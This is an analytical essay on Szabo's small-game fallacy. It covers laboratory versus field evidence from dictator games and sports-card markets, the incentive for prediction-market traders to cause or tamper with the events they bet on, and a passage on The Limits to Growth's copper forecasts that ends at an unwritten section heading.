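# The small-game fallacy in technological forecasting and in claims about advanced AI

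## Szabo's small-game fallacy and how to test for it

The small-game fallacy is the error of applying a conclusion from a simple model to a real situation where something missing from the model would overturn it. The conclusion is correct in the model, which has few players and fixed rules, but the real situation has more players, more possible actions and rules that change. Nick Szabo, an American computer scientist and legal scholar best known for his work on digital currency and smart contracts, named the fallacy in a May 2015 essay on his blog.

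A small game here is an interaction analysed with a fixed list of players, actions, rules and payoffs. The large game is the wider and longer-lasting situation in which the small game takes place. Szabo calls these larger situations "games of life". Outside stakes are what a player gains or loses from an action beyond the payoffs counted in the model.

The essay deals with economics, security and prediction markets (markets in contracts that pay out if a stated event happens). It does not mention artificial intelligence or forecasts of technology, so applying the idea to them extends what Szabo wrote. The extension is fairly natural, because someone who predicts the price of a metal or the progress of a machine also lists the variables that seem to matter and reasons from them. If the list is supposed to contain every relevant variable and action, it is a closed model. The forecaster then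 applies it to an open world, where new actors, actions and rules can appear that no model listed. Part of Szabo's argument may not carry over, though, because much of it is about incentives and a trend line has no incentives.

### Szabo's examples

Szabo mainly criticizes laboratory experiments in economics, in which people play a simple game for small sums that depend on how they play. In many of these games, the profitable move on paper is to cheat or betray, because the game ends there. Szabo objects that the players may deal with each other again next week, and that a damaged reputation can easily lose them more than the few dollars on offer. Even people who are sure they will stay strangers bring moral instincts that, in his view, evolved for long dealings within a group. They have to learn to play selfishly in a one-off anonymous game, which he says is why economics students play more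 selfishly than other students. But people can also bring tribal loyalty or a wish for revenge into the laboratory, so teams from rival schools may do each other more harm than selfishness would call for.

He finds the same mistake in auditing. An auditor checks one set of books, but a trader who deals outside those books can leave them in perfect order while the firm's real position is very different.

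The example closest to Szabo's own work is the design of security systems. People who design blockchains (shared ledgers that many independent computers keep in step) usually aim for incentive-compatibility. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explained in *Software and Bounded Rationality* (2014) that this means it should be in everyone's economic interest to follow the protocol honestly. He added that the usual simplification is to assume that people like money. Szabo objects that a designer who proves this property has proved it only for money that moves inside the system. Suppose a network takes a $1,000 deposit from everyone who helps to run it and confiscates the deposit of anyone who cheats. Inside the system, cheating costs $1,000. But a participant who has bet elsewhere that the network's currency will fall, and who would collect $1,500 if it did, gains $500 by wrecking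 the network, even after losing the deposit. Threats and political motives can have the same effect, but are harder to quantify.

Szabo therefore divides every security protocol into two layers. The "dry" layer is the part that computer scientists can analyse mathematically, such as how much computing it takes to break a code. Those results don't depend on anyone's motives. The "wet" layer is the users and their motives, including those they bring from the large game. He warns designers not to treat an economic argument about the wet layer as if it were as certain as a proof about the dry one.

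### A worked example

Two people play a single round of some trading game. Honest play pays $10 and cheating pays $15, so the analysis of the small game favours cheating by $5. Now add that the two will meet again, and that a cheat expects to lose $20 in later business. The full comparison is

advantage of cheating = $5 − $20 = −$15,

and the advice reverses. Write Δp for the difference between two actions in counted payoffs and Δs for the difference between them in outside stakes. The right choice depends on the sign of Δp + Δs, while the small game gives only the sign of Δp. The small game's advice fails when Δs has the opposite sign to Δp and is larger in size. If the expected loss were $3 instead of $20, the model would still be incomplete, but the advice to cheat would still be right, by $2.

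Suppose the $20 is the expected loss from a one-in-five chance that the partner discovers the cheating and withdraws future business worth $100. If the chance of discovery drops below one in twenty, the expected loss drops below $5 and cheating pays again. The size of an outside stake therefore depends on who can see what, which experimenters can vary.

### Is Szabo right about experiments?

Some experimenters had worried about this long before 2015. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) observed that game theory is about strangers who have no shared history and will never meet again, and asked whether the people in their laboratory fitted that description. Their sharpest test used the dictator game, in which one player divides $10 with another who has no say. A purely selfish dictator keeps all of it. In earlier games run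 by the economist Robert Forsythe and three colleagues, about a fifth of dictators had given away $4 or more. The two players did not know each other's identity, but the experimenter knew who had given what. Hoffman and colleagues suspected that dictators gave partly to avoid looking greedy to the experimenter and to improve their chances of being invited to the next paid experiment.

So they removed the experimenter from the exchange. Fifteen people sat in one room and fourteen in another. One of the fifteen acted as monitor and handed each of the others an unmarked envelope. Twelve of the envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held only blank slips. Each person opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, kept ten pieces of paper in any mixture of bills and slips, and sealed the other ten in the envelope for somebody in the second room. The returned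 envelopes therefore all felt equally thick, and a recipient who found only blank slips could not tell whether there had been money to share. Over three sessions, 36 people had money to divide. Two-thirds of them gave nothing, 84% gave a dollar or less, and only four gave $3 or more.

That is good evidence for the mechanism Szabo describes, because the model of the game had two players, the real situation had three, and removing the third changed what people did. The result fits less well with his remarks about instinct. Szabo holds that anonymity works only if players trust it and have learned to adapt to it, but these people made a single decision without practice, and most of them kept everything.

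Giving also fell without secrecy. In another version, the dictators earned their position by scoring well on a quiz, and the instructions described the division as a sale. Although the experimenter could see every choice, only 4% gave $4 and nobody gave $5. The difference between this version and the secret one was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09). How the dictators got the right to the money seems to matter about as much as whether the experimenter can see their choices.

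Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, pointed out that dictators in earlier experiments still shared the money in about 40% of cases when they had complete anonymity. In their own experiment, people had to earn the money first, and almost nobody gave any away under full anonymity. Szabo can attribute the remaining giving to moral instincts and the selfishness to anonymity. But because his explanation fits either outcome, it gets little support from either, and he doesn't predict in his essay how much people will give when nobody is looking.

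Leaving a possible action out of a game can matter as much as leaving out a player. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, ran the dictator game with nearly 200 dictators and let some of them take money from the other player as well as give it. Far fewer gave money when they could also take it. Gifts that had looked like a taste for fairness were partly a result of the experimenter having made giving nothing the most selfish option.

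The most useful evidence compares the same kind of people inside and outside a laboratory. List (2005), in *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, studied dealers in sports cards, the collectible pictures of athletes that Americans trade at weekend shows. A card's value depends largely on its condition, which ordinary buyers cannot judge well. A grading company called PSA can judge it, and grades cards on a scale up to 10.

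List began with a standard laboratory game. A buyer offers a price between $5 and $80, and a dealer then picks one of five quality levels, which cost the dealer between $4 and $50 and are worth between $6 and $80 to the buyer. A selfish dealer would send the lowest quality whatever the price. A buyer who foresees this would offer $5, and each would gain $1, although the best quality would have given them $30 to share. The dealers instead sent better quality to buyers who offered more, as students had in earlier studies. They still did so when List described the goods as baseball cards, and when buyers walked up to them in a laboratory market and bought real cards.

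Then he sent buyers to dealers on the floor of the shows, who did not know about the experiment. The buyers offered $20 and asked for a card that would earn a grade of 9, or offered $65 and asked for a 10. Afterwards List had PSA grade every card. The table gives his estimates of how much extra value dealers handed over for each extra dollar offered. "Local" dealers often came to the area's shows, or had a shop or an internet business. "Visiting" dealers were unlikely to see the buyer again.

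| Setting | Extra value returned per extra dollar |
| --- | --- |
| Laboratory, abstract goods, single round | $1.10 |
| Laboratory, goods described as baseball cards | $0.65 |
| Laboratory market, real cards, face to face | $0.45 |
| Show floor, all dealers | $0.21 |
| Show floor, local dealers | $0.31 |
| Show floor, visiting dealers | $0.01 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The fall from $0.45 to $0.21 is partly an effect of the price scale. In both places $65 bought a card about one grade better than $20 did, but on the floor this was a step from roughly grade 7 to grade 8, which is worth less than the step from 8 to 9 that buyers got in the laboratory. The difference between local and visiting dealers is much more informative. The two groups behaved alike in the laboratory, but on the floor the visitors provided practically no extra quality for the higher price. Visiting dealers claimed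 a particular grade in 26 of 30 card sales and delivered it in 3, while local dealers made such claims in 27 of 70 sales and delivered in 12. In the laboratory market, dealers made only ten claims in 60 sales and kept all of them.

List could check whether the local dealers were simply nicer people, because they also sold old tickets and ticket stubs, which nobody graded until 2003. PSA announced in April of that year that it would begin grading them, and published its criteria in June. Before the announcement, local dealers gave no better tickets for $30 than for $10, and were no more generous than visitors. Afterward they returned about $0.35 for each extra dollar, while visitors still returned next to nothing. In terms of the worked example, the future business had been valuable all along, but without a grader the chance of discovery was close to zero, and so was the expected loss from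 selling a bad ticket.

As Szabo says, anyone who had used the laboratory results to predict behavior on the show floor would have been wrong. Some economists had made a similar inference, taking kindness in the laboratory as support for a theory of unemployment in which employers pay above the market wage because workers repay generosity with effort. But the closed model of the selfish trader, the kind of theory Szabo blames for misleading people, described the visiting dealers almost exactly. It also described the local dealers once List added reputation, which economists have been modeling for decades. The misleading evidence came from the laboratory, where dealers behaved well while an experimenter watched. The study therefore supports Szabo's account of how outside stakes work, but gives little support to his much broader claim that they undermine most of game theory and much of microeconomics.

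It is also a single study of an unusual market, with 30 observations of card sales by visiting dealers. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List replied to the economist Colin Camerer's defense of laboratory methods and argued that there were still too few comparisons between laboratory and field to draw strong conclusions. List still sees value in laboratory experiments, and his June 2026 paper is titled *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*.

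### Three related ideas

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, published a theory of rational choice in 1954. In it a person lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. Savage meant the theory only for what he called small worlds. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, recalls the two proverbs Savage used to explain this limit. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large one there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains that Savage expected people to start from gut feelings, work out what they would believe after every possible piece of news, and adjust their judgments until they were consistent. Nobody can do that when it is impossible to list all the possible news. Binmore, a game theorist,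 counts a game as a small world "almost by definition" and accepts using the theory inside one. Savage was concerned with what a decision-maker is able to list, whereas Szabo's concern is that analysts leave out things like reputations and side bets, which are often easy to list.

Nassim Taleb coined the term "ludic fallacy," from the Latin word for play, in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. It means studying chance through dice and roulette, where the odds are known, and then treating the risks of ordinary life the same way. His best example is a casino that controlled its gambling risks well but suffered its largest losses elsewhere, including when a tiger mauled a star performer. Taleb's complaint is about probabilities and doesn't require a second player with incentives, since the tiger wasn't responding to any. He also thinks that usually nobody could have named the most important events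 beforehand, whereas people can often identify Szabo's outside stakes by looking beyond the model.

In 1973 the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber contrasted "wicked problems" in public planning with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, where everybody can agree on what the task is and when it is finished. With poverty or crime, people disagree about what the problem is, no list of possible solutions is complete, and each attempt changes the situation permanently, since a city cannot build a motorway as a trial and then take it back. Szabo's remedy, at least in principle, is to add the missing stakes and calculate again. Rittel and Webber go further, because on their account there may be no correct statement of the problem to add the stakes to.

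### The objection that every model simplifies

All of these writers face the same objection. Every model has to leave things out, because a model that included everything would be as hard to understand as the world. If leaving something out were a fallacy, all reasoning with models would be fallacious, including the critics' own.

The reply is correct, but the way to tell whether an omission matters is to work out the size of the error it causes. Binmore's comparison with geometry shows why. Euclid's rule that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees holds on a flat surface, but the earth is round. For a triangle that covers a square kilometre of farmland, the rule is wrong by roughly a millionth of a degree. For a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, the angles add up to 270 degrees. A farmer can therefore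 ignore the earth's curvature, but a navigator has to account for it.

Critics of forecasting often skip this step. Writing in RealClearMarkets in May 2026, Julio Ottino of Northwestern University blamed nearly every major forecasting failure of the past twenty years on treating open systems as closed. That charge is so broad that it fits every forecast, including the ones that succeeded, because every forecaster works from some list. Ottino's account of the 2008 financial crisis is better because it identifies a specific error. He points out that the models were built on the assumption that the correlations of normal times would persist under stress. The effect of such an assumption can be calculated. Suppose five loans each have a one-in-ten chance of default. All five will default together once in 100,000 cases if the defaults are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

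This suggests a test with two parts:

> A conclusion rests on the small-game fallacy if (1) one can name a player, an action, an outside stake or a changeable rule that the model left out, and (2) adding it changes the conclusion.

List's ticket example shows why changeable rules belong on the list. An analyst who concluded in March 2003 that reputation did not improve ticket quality would have been right about the market at the time, but PSA's announcement a month later made that conclusion out of date.

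In the second part of the test, "changes the conclusion" must mean a change that matters for the claim in question: a different choice, a different winner, or a date or quantity far enough off that people would have acted otherwise. A forecaster who includes the right variables but puts a wrong number on one of them has made an ordinary mistake rather than the small-game fallacy, however badly the forecast turns out. A forecaster whose prediction comes true may still have committed the fallacy, since the effects of two omissions can cancel out. Before the outcome is known, a critic can often show only that the omitted factor would change the conclusion if it were large enough. The charge then remains unresolved until someone has a reason to think the factor is that large.

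Taleb would probably find the first part unfair. If the most important omissions are the ones nobody can name, a test that requires naming them will miss them. He has a point, but an unnamed omission could push the result either way, so it is a reason to be less confident in a forecast, not to believe the opposite. People who say the world is more complicated than a model often also say which way the model is wrong, and to support that claim they need to name what is missing.

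The test also applies to the critic's model, because a critic who adds one outside stake may still omit others that matter. In the worked example, the prospect of losing $20 in later business turned the advice against cheating. But if the player is moving away next month, that business is lost either way, and the one-round advice to cheat is right after all.

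## Prediction markets that change the events they forecast

Prediction markets are the only forecasting method Szabo discusses in his essay. The basic contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 5 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 10% chance expects to get back 10 cents on average, so she buys and pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% sells and pushes it down. The price settles where the two sides balance, and people read 5 cents as a 5% chance. This reading is approximate, because fees and the amount of money each side can afford to bet also affect the price.

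The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, reasons in much the same way. Its proposed rule from June, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), describes prices as informative about an event's probability and quick to reflect news. The agency put 2025 trading on its registered exchanges at more than $25 billion. The two best-known exchanges are Kalshi and Polymarket, which also runs an overseas exchange that the CFTC does not regulate.

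Szabo objects that this account assumes a closed model, in which traders only bet on what they know. In the open world, a trader can also make the event happen and collect the same payout. He calls neglecting this incentive the "pure-information fallacy" and treats it as a close relative of the small-game fallacy. His example is a market on a person's death, which also offers money to anyone willing to kill that person.

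### When causing the event pays

Take 100,000 contracts at 5 cents. They cost $5,000 and pay $100,000 if the event happens, for a profit of $95,000. If 5 cents is a fair price and the trader does nothing more, she wins one time in twenty and breaks even on average. To expect a profit, she has to raise the chance of the event. Her expected gain from buying the contracts and then acting is

expected gain = N(q − m) − C − rL,

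where N is the number of contracts, m is the price of each in dollars, q is the chance of the event if she acts, and C is the cost of acting. The last term covers punishment: r is the chance that she is caught and L is what being caught would cost her, including any winnings she has to give back. The table assumes that the act costs $10,000.

| Situation | N(q − m) | rL | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
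| The act always works and carries no risk | $95,000 | $0 | $85,000 |
| The act works half the time | $45,000 | $0 | $35,000 |
| Only 10,000 contracts are for sale | $9,500 | $0 | −$500 |
| 20% chance of a punishment worth $500,000 | $95,000 | $100,000 | −$15,000 |
| Same punishment, but anonymity cuts the chance to 2% | $95,000 | $10,000 | $75,000 |

Market size matters more than the table shows. The 5-cent price applies only to the contracts on offer at that moment, and an order for 100,000 would usually raise it. If she paid 40 cents on average, her profit from winning would drop from $95,000 to $60,000. That profit also comes from whoever took the other side, so it can't be more than they put in.

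A market on an unlikely disaster offers a much better return to a trader who can cause the disaster than to one who can prevent it. The trader who can prevent it would buy the opposite contract at 95 cents and gain only 5 cents on each. To make $95,000, she would need 1.9 million contracts, at a cost of about $1.8 million.

A trader who already holds 100,000 contracts has spent the purchase price whatever they do next. If the event now looks almost certain not to happen, the contracts are about to become worthless, and anything that makes the bet pay off is worth nearly $100,000 to the trader.

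### The Policy Analysis Market

To support his objection, Szabo says that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored a prediction market before the 2003 Iraq war. According to him, it offered a bet on Saddam Hussein's death but allowed no such bets on leaders Washington liked better. He almost certainly means the Policy Analysis Market, but he gets important details wrong.

Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist who helped design the Policy Analysis Market, gives a detailed history of it in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. DARPA began funding research on prediction markets in 2001, and Hanson's team planned one covering eight countries, which Reason (2003) listed as Egypt, Jordan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. Every quarter, traders would forecast each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth,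 along with US involvement there. The designers were most interested in forecasts that combined events, such as how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and how that would affect the price of oil.

A trader with a few contracts can't do much to change Egypt's growth rate. But the head of the firm building the market had also put more dramatic events in the faint background of a sample screen on the project's website, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack from North Korea.

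Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project at a press conference on July 28, 2003 (Mark, *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*, 2003). Wyden called a federal betting parlor on terrorism "grotesque" (*A CASE FOR TERROR FUTURES?*, 2003). DARPA withdrew the next day. Hanson maintains that the senators were wrong to say people would bet on individual attacks. He complains that nobody in Congress asked the team whether the claim was true or whether the offending parts could be dropped.

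The research began before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, but the market never opened. The team had planned to start with a hundred testers that September and admit the public in January 2004. The leader on the sample screen was Arafat, and Hanson mentions no contract on Saddam Hussein's death, either in this project or in the other one DARPA was then funding, whose demonstration markets covered SARS and the US terrorism alert level. Szabo may have been thinking of markets outside the program, since people had used some of those to bet on the toppling of Saddam, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003).

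The mix-up does little harm to Szabo's principle, because a contract on Arafat's death raises the same worry. The small size of the planned bets is a bigger problem for him. Hanson's team had budgeted only $50,000 to subsidize trading, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. A $30 bet at 5 cents would win $570. The hundred testers were to receive $100 each, or $10,000 in total. Nobody could have financed an assassination from these sums. In his more careful wording, Szabo says only that a "sufficiently large" market on a death is an assassination market. A successful trial, however, might have led to a much larger market.

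Hanson's team had worried about manipulation from the start, but its laboratory experiments covered only manipulation of the price. Better-informed traders can take money from someone who pushes a price away from the truth, but a trader who causes the event makes her own bet correct. She does this outside the market, so experiments on prices can't show what people would do there.

The market could also have changed events without a bad actor. DARPA said in *FUTUREMAP PROGRAM CANCELED* (2003) that it had hoped to predict terrorist attacks and thereby prevent them. If officials had acted on a high price and stopped an attack, the forecast would have been false because they acted on it.

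### Episodes from 2025 and 2026

Polymarket formerly settled bets on the daily high temperature in Paris using readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6, 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of April 15, setting the day's high each time.

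NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 that the temperature on April 15 would pass about 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, which implies a price of about half a cent per $1 contract. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the temperature jump and that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. People online speculated that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but a suspicious bet does not prove that the trader tampered with it.

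The French weather service went to the airport police, and Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) from ANJ, the French gambling regulator. ANJ said the case had revealed that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its users in France and the rest of Europe. In July the regulator ordered internet providers to block the site, saying that it advertised illegal gambling.

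Other bettors threatened a journalist. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had landed on open ground near Beit Shemesh, hurting nobody. Polymarket users had been betting on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, in a market that Calcalist's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* put at $23 million. Fabian's *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026) describes how some of them tried to make him change the report, first with requests and later with bribes and threats. In one message, which The Washington Post (2026) reviewed, the sender gave him 90 minutes "to update the lie". In another, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), the senders put their loss at $900,000 and promised to spend at least as much "to finish you".

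Fabian did not give in. Polymarket blocked the accounts of the people who had threatened him and said it would pass their details to the authorities. Like the contract holders above, these bettors had already committed their money. They couldn't call back a missile, so they threatened the person whose report might decide the bet.

Something similar may have happened in November 2025 with a map of the war in Ukraine. Polymarket used the map, published by the American think tank Institute for the Study of War (ISW), to settle a $1.3 million market on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, somebody at ISW marked a Russian advance that had not taken place, and the advance disappeared from the map after the bet paid out. ISW (2025) called the edit unauthorized and apologized,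 but did not give a motive.

George Santos, a former congressman, used Kalshi to bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on February 24, 2026, an outcome he controlled. The law firm Akin Gump describes the trades in *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026). Santos bought Yes contracts, asked his followers on X which suit he should wear, and sold after the price rose. The next day he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and about 40 minutes later he began buying No. On the day of the speech he wrote that watching it on an airport television had not been part of the plan. The No price rose and he sold again.

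The CFTC settled with him on July 31, in its first case of alleged manipulation in a prediction market. He agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay an equal penalty and stay off CFTC-registered exchanges for three years. Kalshi separately imposed a $71,356 penalty and banned him permanently (*NOTICE OF SETTLEMENT OF DISCIPLINARY ACTION*, 2026). Both findings concern misleading statements that moved the price. Neither establishes that he missed the speech because of his bet, although he was free to miss it.

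Most of the other well-known scandals are about inside information. Prosecutors accused a US soldier of using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A former White House teleprompter operator has to pay $172,000 for bets on what President Trump would say, according to CBS News' *Ex-White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for insider bets* (2026). This kind of trading is unfair to the people on the other side, though it may make the price more accurate. It doesn't change the event, so it is not evidence for Szabo's objection.

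### Hanson's reply

Hanson replies that stock markets create the same incentive. Anyone can bet that a company's shares will fall and then bomb its offices, yet this very rarely happens. Other defenders point to investors who buy elderly people's life insurance policies and collect when the insured die. These investors profit from early deaths, so by Szabo's reasoning an assassination market on ordinary people already exists.

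Part of the explanation is that the authorities can trace the money. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American investigators were able to trace purchases of options that gained value when airline shares fell, and they found no link to the attackers. Murder and sabotage are also serious crimes, and courts can confiscate the profits. In the formula, traceable trades raise r and criminal law raises L. Defenders can fairly say that Szabo shows that an incentive exists, but not that it is large enough to outweigh these deterrents.

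The comparison with shares is weaker for many of the contracts now on offer. If a bomb lowered a share price by 10%, a saboteur who had bet $100,000 against the shares would make $10,000. The Paris trader made about 180 times the stake, though stock options can also multiply a small stake. Akin Gump's lawyers also note that relatively few people can affect a large company's fortunes, while the outcome of an event contract can depend on what ordinary individuals choose to do.

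Traceability also depends on the exchange. Polymarket does not ask for proof of identity at registration and pays out in cryptocurrency, whereas Kalshi does ask, according to Reckmann's *Profiting from War* (2026). Kalshi also bars anyone with any influence over an event from trading on it. Checks in the United States are getting stricter. Starting on January 29, 2027, new reporting requirements make exchanges collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). On December 4, 2026, the CFTC also approved a 90-day review for contracts involving assassination, terrorism, war and some other activities, after which it can block the contracts, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Neither step does much to limit anonymous trading on overseas exchanges.

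### Where the objection holds

The objection is strongest when one person can decide the outcome cheaply and legally. At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3" because people had bet on which words would come up. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) put the market at $84,000. DL News reported that it was unclear whether he or his staff had placed any bets, and that the company forbids employees to bet on markets about it. But reading out the words cost him nothing, and when C is zero, even a tiny market can make it profitable to change the outcome. The price on such an event reflects little except what traders expect the person to do, and the person can choose after seeing the price.

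It fails for events that traders cannot influence, such as a country's inflation rate or the weather. People have very little control over the weather, as Gil (2026) noted in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* when Kalshi began settling some of its weather markets with data from The Weather Company in August 2026, but the Paris bettors only needed to change a thermometer's reading. For events like this, the weak point is the measurement used to settle the bet. Szabo does not discuss this weakness, which is fairly easy to fix. If Polymarket had averaged five stations, a 5°C jump at one of them would have moved the result by 1°C.

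A market would have to be large, and the trader well hidden, to motivate a killing, because the punishment is severe and the police investigate. Nothing in the episodes above comes close to that, although the threats against Fabian show that some bettors will threaten violence when enough money is at stake. An exchange that verifies its customers' identities and caps their bets can probably run a market on a leader's survival without putting the leader in much more danger, but a large anonymous exchange can't offer the same assurance.

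Bets on wildfires are probably more dangerous than bets on assassinations. Paddison (2026), in *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*, reported that some exchanges take such bets and that experts fear a disaster. Arson is also a serious crime, but starting a fire costs almost nothing, and the arsonist can be very hard to identify. With C close to zero and r small, a much smaller market could make arson profitable.

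## The Limits to Growth and the bet on metal prices

When copper becomes expensive, mining companies look for more of it and manufacturers try to use less. The most famous forecast that critics accuse of ignoring this reaction is in *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972). The book concluded that if the trends of the time continued, growth in population and industry would stop within a hundred years, probably with a sudden collapse. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the study for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials worried about the world's long-term problems.

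In 1980, the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that metals would not become more expensive, and won. People often cite the bet as evidence against *The Limits to Growth*, although neither man wrote the book and metal prices test only a small part of its argument.

### How World3 works

The team's computer model, World3, simulates five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, capital (mainly factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. About a hundred causal links connect them. The model is very coarse. It has one world population with no countries, one class of long-lasting pollution, and a single resource that stands for all metals and fuels.

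Two feedback loops produce growth. A larger population has more babies, and more factories can build still more. Other loops hold growth back. Less food per person causes more deaths, machines wear out, and industry needs more capital to extract each ton of the resource as it runs down.

In the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, people's values and the economy carry on much as they had since 1900. The modeled world still has about 95% of its original resources in 1970, enough for another 250 years at that year's rate of use. But industry keeps growing and uses them up much faster. A rising share of capital goes into mining, which leaves less for building factories, until new investment can no longer replace the machines that wear out. Industry then shrinks, and farming shrinks with it because farms depend on industry for fertilizer, pesticides and energy. Population keeps rising for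 a while, since a large young generation is still having children, and then falls as food and health care run short.

The authors expected readers to object that technology would solve the problem, so they added technologies and ran the model again.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
| --- | --- |
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources and extensive recycling | Pollution |
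| Twice the resources, recycling and pollution control | Food shortage |
| Twice the resources, recycling, pollution control and doubled crop yields | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, recycling, pollution control and perfect birth control | Food shortage, about 20 years later than without birth control |
| All of these together | Food, resource and pollution crises at the same time |

Only deliberate limits on births and industrial output, combined with better technology, kept the modeled world from declining.

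Each technology in these runs is an improvement of fixed size. In 1975, for example, pollution control cuts the pollution from each unit of output to a quarter of its previous level. Industrial output grows by a percentage every year, so total pollution is back where it started once output has quadrupled. In the model, a food shortage leads society to invest more in farming, but a resource shortage doesn't lead anyone to find new deposits or invent a substitute unless the modelers add these by hand.

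### How long copper would last

For individual metals, the authors used a formula that is easy to check. Let R be the known reserves and U the current yearly use, so that at constant use the reserves would last s = R/U years. If use grows at a rate r, it reaches U·e^(rt) after t years, and the total used by time T is

U(e^(rT) − 1)/r.

The reserves run out when this total equals R, which is the same as sU. Cancelling U and solving for T gives

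T = ln(rs + 1)/r.

The book lists copper reserves of 308 million tons, enough for 36 years at constant use, and a projected average growth in use of 4.6% a year. The formula then gives ln(2.656)/0.046, or 21.2 years. With five times the reserves, s rises to 180 years and the formula gives ln(9.28)/0.046, or 48.4 years. The book gives 21 and 48 years, so its arithmetic is correct.

If copper use grows by 4.6% a year, the time until copper runs out depends little on the size of the reserves. Each doubling of the reserves adds at most ln 2/0.046, or about 15 years, because the world would be using copper so fast by then. At constant use, five times the reserves would last 180 years.

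Meadows and colleagues warned that real availability would depend on much more complicated factors than this formula includes. They had also built a separate model of a single metal, with varying ore grades, improving mining technology, substitution, and consumers who respond to prices. A metal like chromium would last about 400 years at constant use and 95 years by the formula. In the detailed model it lasted 125 years, about a third longer than by the formula, or 145 if a discovery doubled the reserves at the start. Meadows and colleagues had therefore considered prices, though critics can fairly complain that World3 itself has no such price response.

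### What happened to copper

The US Geological Survey's current figures, in *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), put world reserves at 980 million tons and 2025 mine production at 23 million tons. At constant use, those reserves would last about 43 years, compared with 36 years in the 1972 table. Yet the world has since used more copper than the 308 million tons listed in that table, which would have run out around 2006 even if use had never grown.

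This is possible because reserves are only the copper that companies have located and can mine profitably. Better mining methods or a higher price can turn unprofitable rock into reserves, and companies have little reason to pay for exploring deposits they won't need for decades. Flanagan also reports an estimate that, as of 2015, known deposits held 1.5 billion tons of unmined copper and undiscovered deposits held another 3.5 billion.

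The projected growth rate was also too high. The book's figures imply that the world used about 8.6 million tons a year around 1970. Growth of 4.6% a year would have raised this to more than 100 million tons by 2025. The actual figure of 23 million tons implies growth of about 1.8% a year, well below even the book's low projection of 3.4%. The next table shows the formula's results for growth rates of 4.6% and 1.8%.

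| Reserves | Growth in use | Years from 1970 | Copper runs out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 308 million tons | 4.6% | 21 | 1991 |
| 308 million tons | 1.8% | 28 | 1998 |
| Five times as much | 4.6% | 48 | 2018 |
| Five times as much | 1.8% | 80 | 2050 |

If reserves had stayed at 308 million tons, copper would have run out long ago even at the actual growth rate, so leaving out discovery was enough to make the 21-year figure useless as a forecast. The allowance of five times the reserves was a good guess. Miners had extracted about 600 million tons in all of history up to 2015, and have extracted roughly 200 million since. Today's reserves plus everything mined since 1970 total between 1.4 and 1.8 billion tons, about five times the 1970 reserves. The 48-year figure failed mainly because copper use grew much more slowly than expected.

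It is hard to say how much of that slowdown was a response to prices. Flanagan lists many substitutes: aluminum in power cables and car radiators, optical fiber in telecommunications, and plastic in water pipes. But *The Limits to Growth* had observed that Americans' use of copper leveled off as they became richer, so part of the error may be an ordinary mistake about the growth of demand.

### The bet between Ehrlich and Simon

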